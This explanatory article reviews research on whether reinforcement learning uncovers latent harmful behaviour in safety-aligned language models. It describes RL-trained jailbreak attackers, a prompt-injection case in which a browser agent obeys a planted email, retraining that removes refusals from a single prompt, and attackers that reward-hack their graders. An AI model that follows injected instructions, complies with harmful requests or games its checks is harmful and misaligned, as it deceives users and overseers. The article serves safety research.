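# Can reinforcement learning uncover latent harmful behaviour in safety-aligned language models?

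## What do safety training and reinforcement learning do to a language model?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that build chat models train them to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud, weapons and other harms. Researchers call a model safety-aligned if, after this safety training, it answers ordinary questions and declines dangerous ones. Reinforcement learning (RL) is further training in which the model writes answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RL to make models more helpful, better at mathematics and often safer. RL can also undo safety alignment if the scoring rule favours compliance with harmful requests.

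In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that anyone can download. They gave it 820 harmful requests from two public collections and had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, grade each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Averaged over the two collections, 1.79% of replies earned a 5, and the mean grade was 1.15. The researchers then trained the model further by RL on 64 harmful prompts, with no example answers. When they repeated the test, 96.86% of replies earned a 5. The training did not reduce the model's general ability as measured by its average accuracy on two text-classification tests and a set of school mathematics problems, which rose from 78.28% to 80.93%.

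The first result, 1.79%, accurately recorded how the model responded to those requests with one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But such a quick reversal makes it doubtful that a low score is evidence of something more durable, as people tend to assume, for instance that the model cannot help with harm or has lost any tendency to do so. What the 1.79% establishes depends on what safety training changes in a model and what a short round of RL can add.

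### From text predictor to chat model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, then 100 billion tokens of selected material such as code and mathematics, then another 50 to 100 billion to help them handle long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, these stages took about 47 days, and turning the base model into an assistant took about nine. Safety training usually happens in this much shorter phase, called post-training.

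A base model continues text, so when given a question, it may answer or produce more questions of the same kind. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to answer by imitation. The trainer supplies prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. For safety, the trainer includes harmful requests paired with refusals. For SFT, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, used about nine million examples from 17 public datasets. Other language models wrote many of the answers.

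RL usually follows SFT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out a three-step process that later developers adapted. The researchers started with SFT. Next, people compared answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used their choices to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and RL trained the language model to write answers that scored higher. Human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes two later variations: the preferences may come from AI evaluators instead of people, and direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and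 adjusts the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek combined several kinds of score in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics it checked the final answer against a known solution, and for programming it ran the code against test cases. RL with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by another of its models. For safety, it trained a separate reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and this model graded the visible reasoning as well as the final answer. DeepSeek used the same RL algorithm for all of these rewards. The algorithm contains nothing specific to safety, so the trainer's choice of reward determines whether the model learns to solve equations, refuse requests or comply with them.

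Rewards from a learned model can lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well that the trainer did not intend. DeepSeek therefore used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final RL stage. For the same reason, Chang and colleagues put mathematics and code, whose scores are hard to game, early in training and preference training last.

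In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, SFT, which trains the model to imitate example answers, produced nearly all of the measured drop in unsafe answers, and the later stages reversed a little of it. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the saved model from each stage in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. On SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and the chat version did so 3.0% of the time after SFT. The rate rose after DPO and fell to 3.9% after RL. On another test set, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT and ended at 9.8%. Some of the base model's safe answers on SORRY-Bench may have been off-topic rather than refusals, because an answer counted as unsafe only if it gave substantive help with the request.

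### Counting refusals

A refusal is a reply that declines the request. Researchers usually summarise a safety test with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get an answer counted as harmful. This rate depends on how the replies are counted, and three methods are common. The simplest searches each reply for stock phrases of refusal and counts the reply as harmful if it finds none. Another uses a trained classifier to assign each reply a risk score. The third uses a judge model, a language model with written instructions for grading replies.

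Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied all three to the same experiments in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight jailbreaks, which reword or disguise a request so that a model will answer it, against three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests each.

| Scoring method | Mean of eight attacks | Requests in rare languages | Requests framed as layered fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
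| Refusal phrases | 68.3% | 96.0% | 66.0% |
| Trained classifier | 20.0% | 62.7% | 0% |
| Judge model | 26.8% | 2.7% | 37.3% |

Translation into rare languages had the highest success rate of the eight attacks when phrase matching scored the replies, and the lowest when the judge model did. The researchers read 50 of one target's replies to this attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help. The classifier scored the fiction attack at zero, while the judge model scored it as successful in more than a third of cases, so the classifier was not simply a stricter version of phrase matching. Without independent human labels for each reply, nobody can tell which method made the errors in such a case.

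The chance of getting a harmful answer also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety attempts give a chance of about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues saw this effect in Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model. In their main benchmark, none of the 50 undisguised requests succeeded. When they repeated each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, the judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Phrase matching counted a success for every request, though some of the replies it counted were incoherent. A model with a measured rate of zero may therefore still produce harmful answers occasionally, which matters when a training method can reinforce rare answers.

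The attack success rate also depends on how harmful a reply must be to count as a success. Before any harmful training, another model in Liu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had a mean harmfulness grade of 3.09 out of 5 on one test set but an attack success rate of only 33.67%, because replies graded 3 or 4 did not count. Models that reason in writing before they answer can give harmful help in the reasoning and then refuse in the final answer, so Latif and colleagues reported harmfulness in the reasoning and in the answer separately.

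Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argued in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared fairly only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the judge tracks what the researchers mean by harm. Safety researchers often compare rates that fail the first condition, which is like judging a new drug better because its two-year survival rate exceeds the old drug's three-year rate. They also noted growing doubt about treating refusal as equivalent to safety.

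We can't conclude that Llama-3-8B-Instruct is safer than the finished Olmo 3 from their respective rates of 1.79% and 3.9%. The two studies used different requests and judge models, and one counted any substantive help while the other counted only the highest grade. The increase from 1.79% to 96.86% is much more reliable because Liu and colleagues used the same requests, judge and threshold before and after training.

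### How the training step works

Liu and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The previous standard method, proximal policy optimization, needed an additional network, often about as large as the language model, to estimate at each point in an answer how good the answer was likely to be. GRPO avoids the need for this network by comparing several answers to the same prompt with one another.

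Each step starts with a prompt, for which the model writes a group of answers. A scorer gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then works out an advantage for each answer, a number that expresses how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the whole group. Finally, training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

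Suppose the model writes four answers to the question "What is 17 × 24?" and one is right. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.433, using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of answers.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 374 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |

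The model produced a correct solution by chance, without having been shown one, and the update made that answer and whatever reasoning led to it more likely. The rarer correct answers are in a group, the larger the advantage each one gets. In a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1, a single correct answer would have an advantage of +3.87, and each of the fifteen wrong answers would have an advantage of −0.26.

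If all four answers had been wrong, or all four right, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such prompts and draws others until each one in the batch has produced both successes and failures. The main limit of this kind of RL is that it can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, at least in part. For the same reason, the results of harmful RL are relevant to latent behaviour, meaning behaviour that a model can produce but almost never shows under ordinary prompting.

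A reward can give partial credit. Suppose a teacher scores four weak essays 2, 2, 2 and 3 out of 10. The advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last, the same as in the multiplication example, because the formula subtracts the average score and divides by the spread. The best essay is therefore reinforced just as strongly, even though it is weak. The next round's essays may be slightly better, and they are again compared only with each other, so over many rounds a model's writing can become very different from what it first produced. With partial rewards, the fact that RL brought out a behaviour is therefore weaker evidence that the finished behaviour was present at the start.

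In its usual form, GRPO also gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so a lucky guess at the end rewards the faulty reasoning before it. GRPO clips the change in each token's probability to keep single updates small. *DAPO* illustrates the effect with the common limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can gain credit only up to 0.012 in one update, so rare tokens need repeated reinforcement, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unlimited.

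### The KL penalty

Clipping limits each update separately, while the KL penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a fixed reference, usually the model as it was before RL began. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose the starting model answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. If training moves it to an even split, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If training moves it to 99% "yes" instead, the divergence is only about 0.07. The penalty is therefore much larger when training makes a rare answer common. The trainer multiplies the divergence by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the objective, so a change to the model improves the objective only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty.

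The penalty holds a model near its starting point, so it favours continued refusal in a model that starts out refusing harmful requests. It would hold an unsafe model near its unsafe starting point just as firmly. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight forty times smaller for R1 than for DeepSeekMath. For R1 it also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, which limits the speed of drift more than the total distance. *DAPO* left the penalty out on the grounds that training from human feedback is supposed to improve a model without taking it far from its starting point, whereas a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from it anyway. *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for Hugging Face's free public training library, gives a default weight of zero and describes omitting the term as common practice.

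### Examples or a score

SFT requires finished example answers. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) notes that good examples are expensive and that SFT treats the one supplied answer as uniquely correct when many others would do. RL requires only prompts and a scorer, so it suits any task where judging an answer is easier than writing one.

Removing a model's refusals by SFT requires harmful example answers, which someone must write or get from a model without safeguards. Liu and colleagues point to the effort and ethical problems this involves. RL training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns only from scored answers that it wrote itself. It is therefore harder to argue after harmful RL than after harmful SFT that the model learned to copy what the trainer showed it. But the scores still bring in outside information, and many rounds of scoring can convey a good deal,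 so the absence of example answers does not settle where the behaviour came from.

Researchers can also use RL to test a model without changing it. They train a separate attacker model and reward it whenever a prompt it writes draws a harmful answer from the target. Because the target's weights stay the same, each success reveals something the released model already does in response to some input. Researchers who train the target itself, as Liu and colleagues did, end up with different weights and have to draw conclusions about the original model from the changed model's behaviour. An attacker model can be used on any system that accepts questions, whereas training the target requires access to its weights or to a service that will change them on request.

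### Who can train a model further

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it however they like, and no provider can check the data or the reward. Training still takes skill and computing power, but both are smaller obstacles than they were. Chang and colleagues observe that many teams can now start from a public model instead of training their own. The RL stages of their recipe, for a model with 106 billion parameters, ran on 8 to 32 server nodes. Small models need far less computing power. Hugging Face illustrates its trainer with a short script that trains a model with half a billion parameters on mathematics in about a day, using eight graphics processors.

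Customers of commercial training services have less freedom. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer uploads data and the provider picks the algorithm and its settings, runs the training and hosts the finished model. The provider can filter the data or alter the training method to protect safety alignment. It usually does not repeat the safety training afterwards, because repeating it for every customer would cost too much and could reduce the performance the customer paid for. Such services mostly offered SFT at first, but OpenAI introduced a reinforcement fine-tuning service in December 2024. Some customers unintentionally weaken a model's safety by uploading data they have not inspected.

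Developers have the fullest access to their models and routinely train them further, for ordinary aims such as better code or longer reasoning. But Chang and colleagues point out that the order of the training stages does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters. Those gains include refusals, and in Olmo 3 the unsafe rate rose after SFT, though nobody intended it to.

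## Can reinforcement learning find harmful behaviour by searching for prompts?

Researchers can use reinforcement learning to look for a model's failures without changing its weights. They train a separate attacker model to write prompts that draw harmful answers from the model under test, called the target. This is an automated form of red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and colleagues with introducing the approach in 2022, with a classifier of toxic language as the scorer.

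### The 2024 experiment on Mistral-7B

Bahrami Karkevandi, Vishwamitra and Najafirad (2024) used a prompt search to answer the question in their title, *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* Their attacker wrote triggers, short strings of tokens that follow a harmful request and make the target less likely to refuse it. Such triggers often look like gibberish.

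The researchers first collected triggers that worked on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model. They found these with GCG, an older method that calculates how each token affects a model's output, which requires access to the weights. They trained a small attacker model with 82 million parameters to imitate the triggers, then used RL to adapt it to Mistral-7B-Instruct. They treated Mistral as if it were closed, only sending it text and reading its replies. The attacker earned more reward the more closely Mistral's reply resembled a sentence of agreement, because a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to help.

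The requests came from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. Before RL, a GCG trigger made for Vicuna worked on Mistral for 88% of the 100 requests used in training and 87% of 400 others. After RL, the rates were 93% and 91%.

These gains amount to five more training requests and about sixteen more held-out ones, so the GCG trigger had nearly reached the final success rate before RL began. The paper gives no success rate for Mistral without a trigger, so it is unclear how much the GCG trigger itself contributed. It tested one target and gives a single figure for each condition, with no range over repeated runs.

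The measure of success is also flawed. A reply counted as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase, and the reward was higher for replies that sounded agreeable. RL could therefore raise the success rate by getting Mistral to agree and then say nothing useful. When Nguyen and colleagues compared scoring methods, phrase matching counted more than twice as many successes as a judge model, which suggests that this problem can be large. Bahrami Karkevandi and colleagues conceded that phrase matching is not robust, though they cited earlier work that found it close to human judgement. They called their paper "only a spark to motivate future work". Their experiment shows that RL can adapt a known attack to a model whose weights the attacker cannot access, but it is weak evidence that RL uncovers hidden behaviour.

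### Attackers that write readable prompts

Later attackers wrote prompts in ordinary language and did much more of the searching themselves. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to write prompts that bring about a described behaviour. They first collected ordinary prompts, recorded the target model's replies and trained the attacker to guess the prompt from the reply. The attacker then proposed several prompts for a desired reply, and they used DPO to train it to favour those that made the reply more probable.

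In some runs, the attacker learned to ask the target to repeat the desired text, which works but reveals little. The researchers added rounds of training that penalised prompts like those from earlier rounds, and the attacker found other strategies. It succeeded on every request in a subset of AdvBench against Llama-3.1-8B and on 98% against the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The same approach drew out false statements and abnormal behaviours taken from a psychology manual, with success rates above 80% for each.

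Transluce, a non-profit research lab that took part in this work, has also trained RL agents to write realistic prompts for open-weight Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The behaviours these prompts elicited included encouragement of self-harm. Transluce's entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes the purpose as finding a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows a given behaviour.

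Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used GRPO to train attackers against GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model. Some attackers could send only one message, while others could converse for up to five turns and adapt to each reply. The training requests came from AdvBench. The table gives success rates on a different set, HarmBench, where a separate classifier judged the replies. Each attacker had the same written instructions before and after RL.

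| Attacker | Messages allowed | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | up to 5 | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | up to 5 | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning first | 1 | 0.5% | 71.0% |

This is far better evidence for RL than the Mistral result. The gains range from 31 to 70 points, and the comparison with the untrained attacker separates the effect of RL from that of the instructions. The strongest attacker also succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three smaller models from Microsoft, Meta and Google that were not used in its training.

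Part of the improvement came from overcoming the attackers' own safety training. Before about ten steps of RL, Qwen3.5-9B often recognised in its reasoning that the task was adversarial and held back. The attackers also had to learn how to attack another model, because willingness alone was not enough. A version of Qwen2.5-14B that had lost its refusals through RL that rewarded harmful answers reached only 55% on HarmBench with several messages, slightly less than the ordinary version before RL.

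### Developers' own attackers

OpenAI has used RL-trained attackers mainly to look for prompt injections. These are instructions the user never gave, planted in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while it works. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained against the agent in the Atlas browser. The attacker could try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before submitting it. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker also found strategies that were absent from OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign and from outside reports. OpenAI responded with a security update that included a newly trained model.

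Its successor, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), was much larger. It started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computing power as the RL stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker trained alongside a varied group of defenders, which earned reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find new ones. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

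OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. RL doesn't account for the whole difference. GPT-5.5 without the extra training roughly matched the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it. It did much better when it could query the target first, though not as well as GPT-Red.

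These results are less direct evidence of latent harmful behaviour than the Microsoft results. A prompt injection tests whether an agent follows instructions from the wrong source, and a model that refuses every openly harmful request could still fail that test. Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-Red to get past refusals, but they trained it less on this than on prompt injection.

### What a successful prompt shows

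If a prompt elicits a harmful answer from a model whose weights are fixed, the test cannot have trained that behaviour into the model. The finding also matters in practice, because anyone who can send the same prompt may get the same result.

The result holds only if the answer is really harmful, and reward hacking can put that in doubt. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the target was told never to use certain symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. The researchers report that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this, so someone has to read a sample of the successes before trusting the success rate.

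A prompt can also supply the harmful content itself. If the prompt is a request to translate dangerous instructions, the reply shows that the model will process such text, but is little evidence of what the model would provide unaided. When Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red to get past refusals, they rejected these attacks, as well as prompts that did not resemble a plausible conversation.

Even when a search finds a prompt that does produce harmful behaviour, this doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the prompt may be one that no user would ever write. But a very rare behaviour can matter if enough people use the model. One that occurs once in a million requests has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, yet would occur about a thousand times in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates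 the probability that each test request produces the behaviour, then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the risk at a much larger scale. Such a forecast covers the requests a model is likely to receive, whereas a trained attacker looks for the worst request it can find.

### What a failed search shows

If an attacker writes 1,000 independent prompts and none works, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the prompts this attacker writes would succeed. This bound does not apply to a different attacker, or to the same one after more training.

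RL adds a difficulty of its own, because an attacker that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) calls this the cold-start problem. If success is all or nothing, an attacker trained with GRPO learns only from groups of prompts that contain both successes and failures. If each of K prompts succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of such a mixed group is

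1 − s^K − (1 − s)^K

With groups of 16 and a success rate of 10%, about 81% of groups contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% do, and most of the computing power is wasted. The initial success rate against a robust frontier model is almost zero, so a flat training curve may mean that the target is safe, or only that the attacker had too few successes to learn from. Partial credit, which Bullwinkel and colleagues used, makes training less likely to stall completely.

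An attacker that does learn may still explore too little. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that theirs narrowed to a few ways of framing requests, and the methods they tried for keeping it varied did not solve the problem. They also trained a defender, Qwen2.5-7B, against the 14-billion-parameter attacker. The defender's failure rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of jailbreaks in a different style. The researchers suggest that the attacker's narrow range may be the reason.

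The same caution applies to OpenAI's announcement that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message, worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train that model. Attacks that people wrote for a public competition provide independent support, since none worked on GPT-5.6 apart from one that was counted as a success through a grading error. But those attacks were a fixed set that nobody had adapted to the new model. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

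The best way to learn how much a search misses is to run it on a model with a known fault. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user. In an earlier exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent found the goal in only 13% of its attempts, even though it could examine the model's internal workings as well as chat with it. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. These agents were not RL-trained prompt writers, so the rates do not carry over directly, but they show that a capable search can easily miss a behaviour that is present.

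A failed search is more informative when the tester reports what it cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports the cost of finding universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many different harmful requests. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but found them for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Readers can use these figures to compare the effort an attacker would need, but not to conclude that the more resistant models have no universal jailbreaks.

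### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

Rewarding the target itself for harmful answers is a stronger test, because training can alter the refusals directly and the attacker no longer has to find words that get past them. However, the test ends with a different model from the one under examination. Bullwinkel and colleagues present their method as an extension of work that used GRPO to train the target in this way. In their method, the reward still depends on the target's harmful answer but goes to the model that wrote the prompt.

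A prompt search can be enough to determine whether a small open-weight model can give harmful answers. Without changing any weights, Li and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B on every request they tried. Liu and colleagues retrained the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their new finding was how little training it took before the model normally gave harmful answers to plain requests.

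The two tests differ most when the prompt search finds no harmful behaviour in a model but the model shows it after training. The search may have missed a prompt that would have worked on the original model. Or the training may have created the behaviour, or combined abilities that no prompt could have combined. The success rate after training is the same in either case, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how quickly the behaviour appeared and what changed inside the model.

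## Does rewarding harmful answers undo safety training?

Five research groups have used RL to reward safety-aligned models for harmful answers, and all five found that harmful answers became far more common. Most of their tests used open-weight models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. The groups report very different final rates of harmful answers, partly because they judged the answers differently. The evidence that RL does more damage than SFT is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

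The first results came from SFT. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. The experiment showed that a little imitation can override safety training. It didn't test what happens when a model has to find harmful answers itself, because each example included an answer to imitate. According to Liu and colleagues, the first study of harmful RL was by Rosati and colleagues, who used proximal policy optimization and DPO.

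### Sixty-four prompts and no answers

Liu and colleagues raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 1.79% to 96.86%, then did the same to four other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 64 training prompts covered 16 categories of harm and came from a different collection than the 820 test requests, so the models could not score well just by memorising answers to the training prompts.

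During training, another language model graded each answer on a five-level scale, so an answer that hedged or partly helped could score higher than a refusal. The model being trained could therefore start learning before it had ever fully complied.

For comparison, the researchers trained each model by SFT on the same 64 prompts, using harmful answers written by a language model without safeguards. The table shows the average attack success rate over the two test collections and the average accuracy on the classification and mathematics tests.

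| Model | Attack success before | After SFT | After RL | Accuracy before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.8% | 84.3% | 96.9% | 78.3% | 66.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6% | 87.2% | 97.8% | 81.0% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5% | 79.7% | 94.8% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 89.7% | 94.1% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.1% | 84.5% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 82.8% | 82.7% |

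The first four models had dedicated safety training, and harmful training raised each one's rate of fully harmful answers from under 6% to at least 94%. The DeepSeek model had no dedicated safety training and gave fully harmful answers 29% of the time before any harmful training, so its result is weaker evidence about whether RL undoes safety training.

After RL, accuracy stayed about the same or rose in four models, but fell by almost six points in Llama-3.1-8B. The DeepSeek model gained eight points from RL and just as many from SFT. Training may have changed how the model formats or finishes its answers, since harmful requests are unlikely to have taught it arithmetic.

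The result for Llama-3-8B held when Liu and colleagues changed the set-up. When they used a different model to grade the answers during training, the final rate was 93.7%. The KL penalty gave little protection, since the rate still reached 87% or 94% with it, depending on how they applied it.

Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was more resistant to the attack. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the attack success rate reached 69.7%, compared with 91.5% when reasoning was switched off. The reasoning seems to have given the model another chance to refuse. The attack success rate reached the 94.1% shown in the table only after the researchers changed the training further.

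The best of four jailbreak methods tested on the original Llama-3-8B, with its weights unchanged, succeeded 70.0% of the time. Retraining was more effective and also removed the need to disguise the request.

### One mild request

The method needed fewer than 64 prompts. Llama-3-8B reached 89.1% with ten and 98.2% with 314. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of prompts to one.

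The researchers, all at Microsoft, trained fifteen models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on a single prompt, which asked for a fake news article that could cause panic. The prompt did not ask for violence, explicit content or help with a crime. Each model wrote several answers at a time, and GPT-4.1 graded them for how directly they met the request, how harmful they were and how much detail they gave. The researchers then tested each model on five sets of harmful requests.

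GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, is one of the clearest cases because it refused most harmful requests before training. Training on a single request about fake news raised its rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench from 13% to 93%. The benchmark covers 44 categories of harm, with ten requests in each. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers in 25 categories, and its highest rate was in medical advice, where it answered seven of the ten requests. After training, the rate was at least 60% in every category, including violent crime, fraud and malware.

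Such a wide spread suggests that the model's refusals share a common mechanism, because the spread would be surprising if the model had learned to refuse each kind of harm separately. The researchers' tests of the model's internal workings also support this.

The increase was smaller on StrongREJECT, another public set of harmful requests, where GPT-OSS-20B's score rose from 0.2% to 46%. The StrongREJECT evaluator scores each reply between 0 and 1, so a model that stops refusing still earns only partial credit for vague or poor answers. The table compares the two tests for six of the fifteen models, each trained on the single prompt.

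| Model | SORRY-Bench before | After | StrongREJECT before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4% | 83.9% | 0.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13.2% | 93.0% | 0.2% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4% | 97.5% | 2.2% | 72.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.3% | 76.4% | 17.5% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 91.6% | 9.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77.7% | 95.9% | 36.3% | 52.4% |

Six of the fifteen models gave harmful answers to more than half of the SORRY-Bench requests before any harmful training. For these models, a high rate of harmful answers after that training mostly reflects weak safety training to begin with.

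Russinovich and colleagues summarise each method with a combined score:

combined score = attack success rate × (ability after training / ability before training)

Six ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following measure the model's ability. The score multiplies a method's rate of harmful answers by the fraction of ability the model keeps, so a method can't score highly by breaking the model. A method that gets harmful answers 90% of the time but halves the model's ability scores 0.45, while one that gets them 80% of the time and leaves ability intact scores 0.80.

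RL with many prompts scored 81% on average across the models, and RL with the single prompt scored 79%. Two earlier methods that edit a model directly scored lower. Abliteration, which removes a "refusal direction" from the model's internal activations so that it refuses less, scored 69%. TwinBreak, which finds and removes parameters linked to safety, scored 58%. The TwinBreak average excludes GPT-OSS and the four Ministral models, which its public code did not support.

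RL's lead over abliteration comes largely from one model family, Ministral. The researchers used abliterated models released by others, and some of the Ministral ones barely worked. One solved 1.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 84.8% for the original. On the eleven models outside that family, the average attack success rate over the five tests was about 82% for abliteration, 84% for RL with many prompts and 83% for RL with one. RL was more consistent. With one prompt, its success rate ranged from 76% to 90% across those models, while abliteration's ranged from 61% to 93%.

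The average also understates the single-prompt models' losses. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer, fell for 13 of the 15 models, and by more than ten points for six of them. The distilled DeepSeek model based on Llama fell from 58.6% to 25.0%. Most models' scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed.

### How quickly refusals disappear

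*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) tested three models at intervals during reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers. The test requests were about biochemical hazards and cybercrime, and a separate model scored the answers from 0 to 10 for harm and technical detail.

| Training steps | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
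| 50 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.3 |

Llama-3-8B barely changed for 20 steps, then lost nearly all its refusals within the next 30. Only Llama and Ministral fit Cao's description of a collapse within 50 steps. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 2.5 at step 50 and took most of the 200 steps to reach a high score.

Partial credit can lead a model from refusal to compliance, as one model's answers to a request for help cracking WiFi passwords show. At step 1 the model refused and scored 0. At step 10 it still refused but added some legitimate tips for getting online, and scored 2. The tips were harmless, but training favoured them because they scored higher than a plain refusal. By step 20 the model was describing ways to break in, and scored 9.

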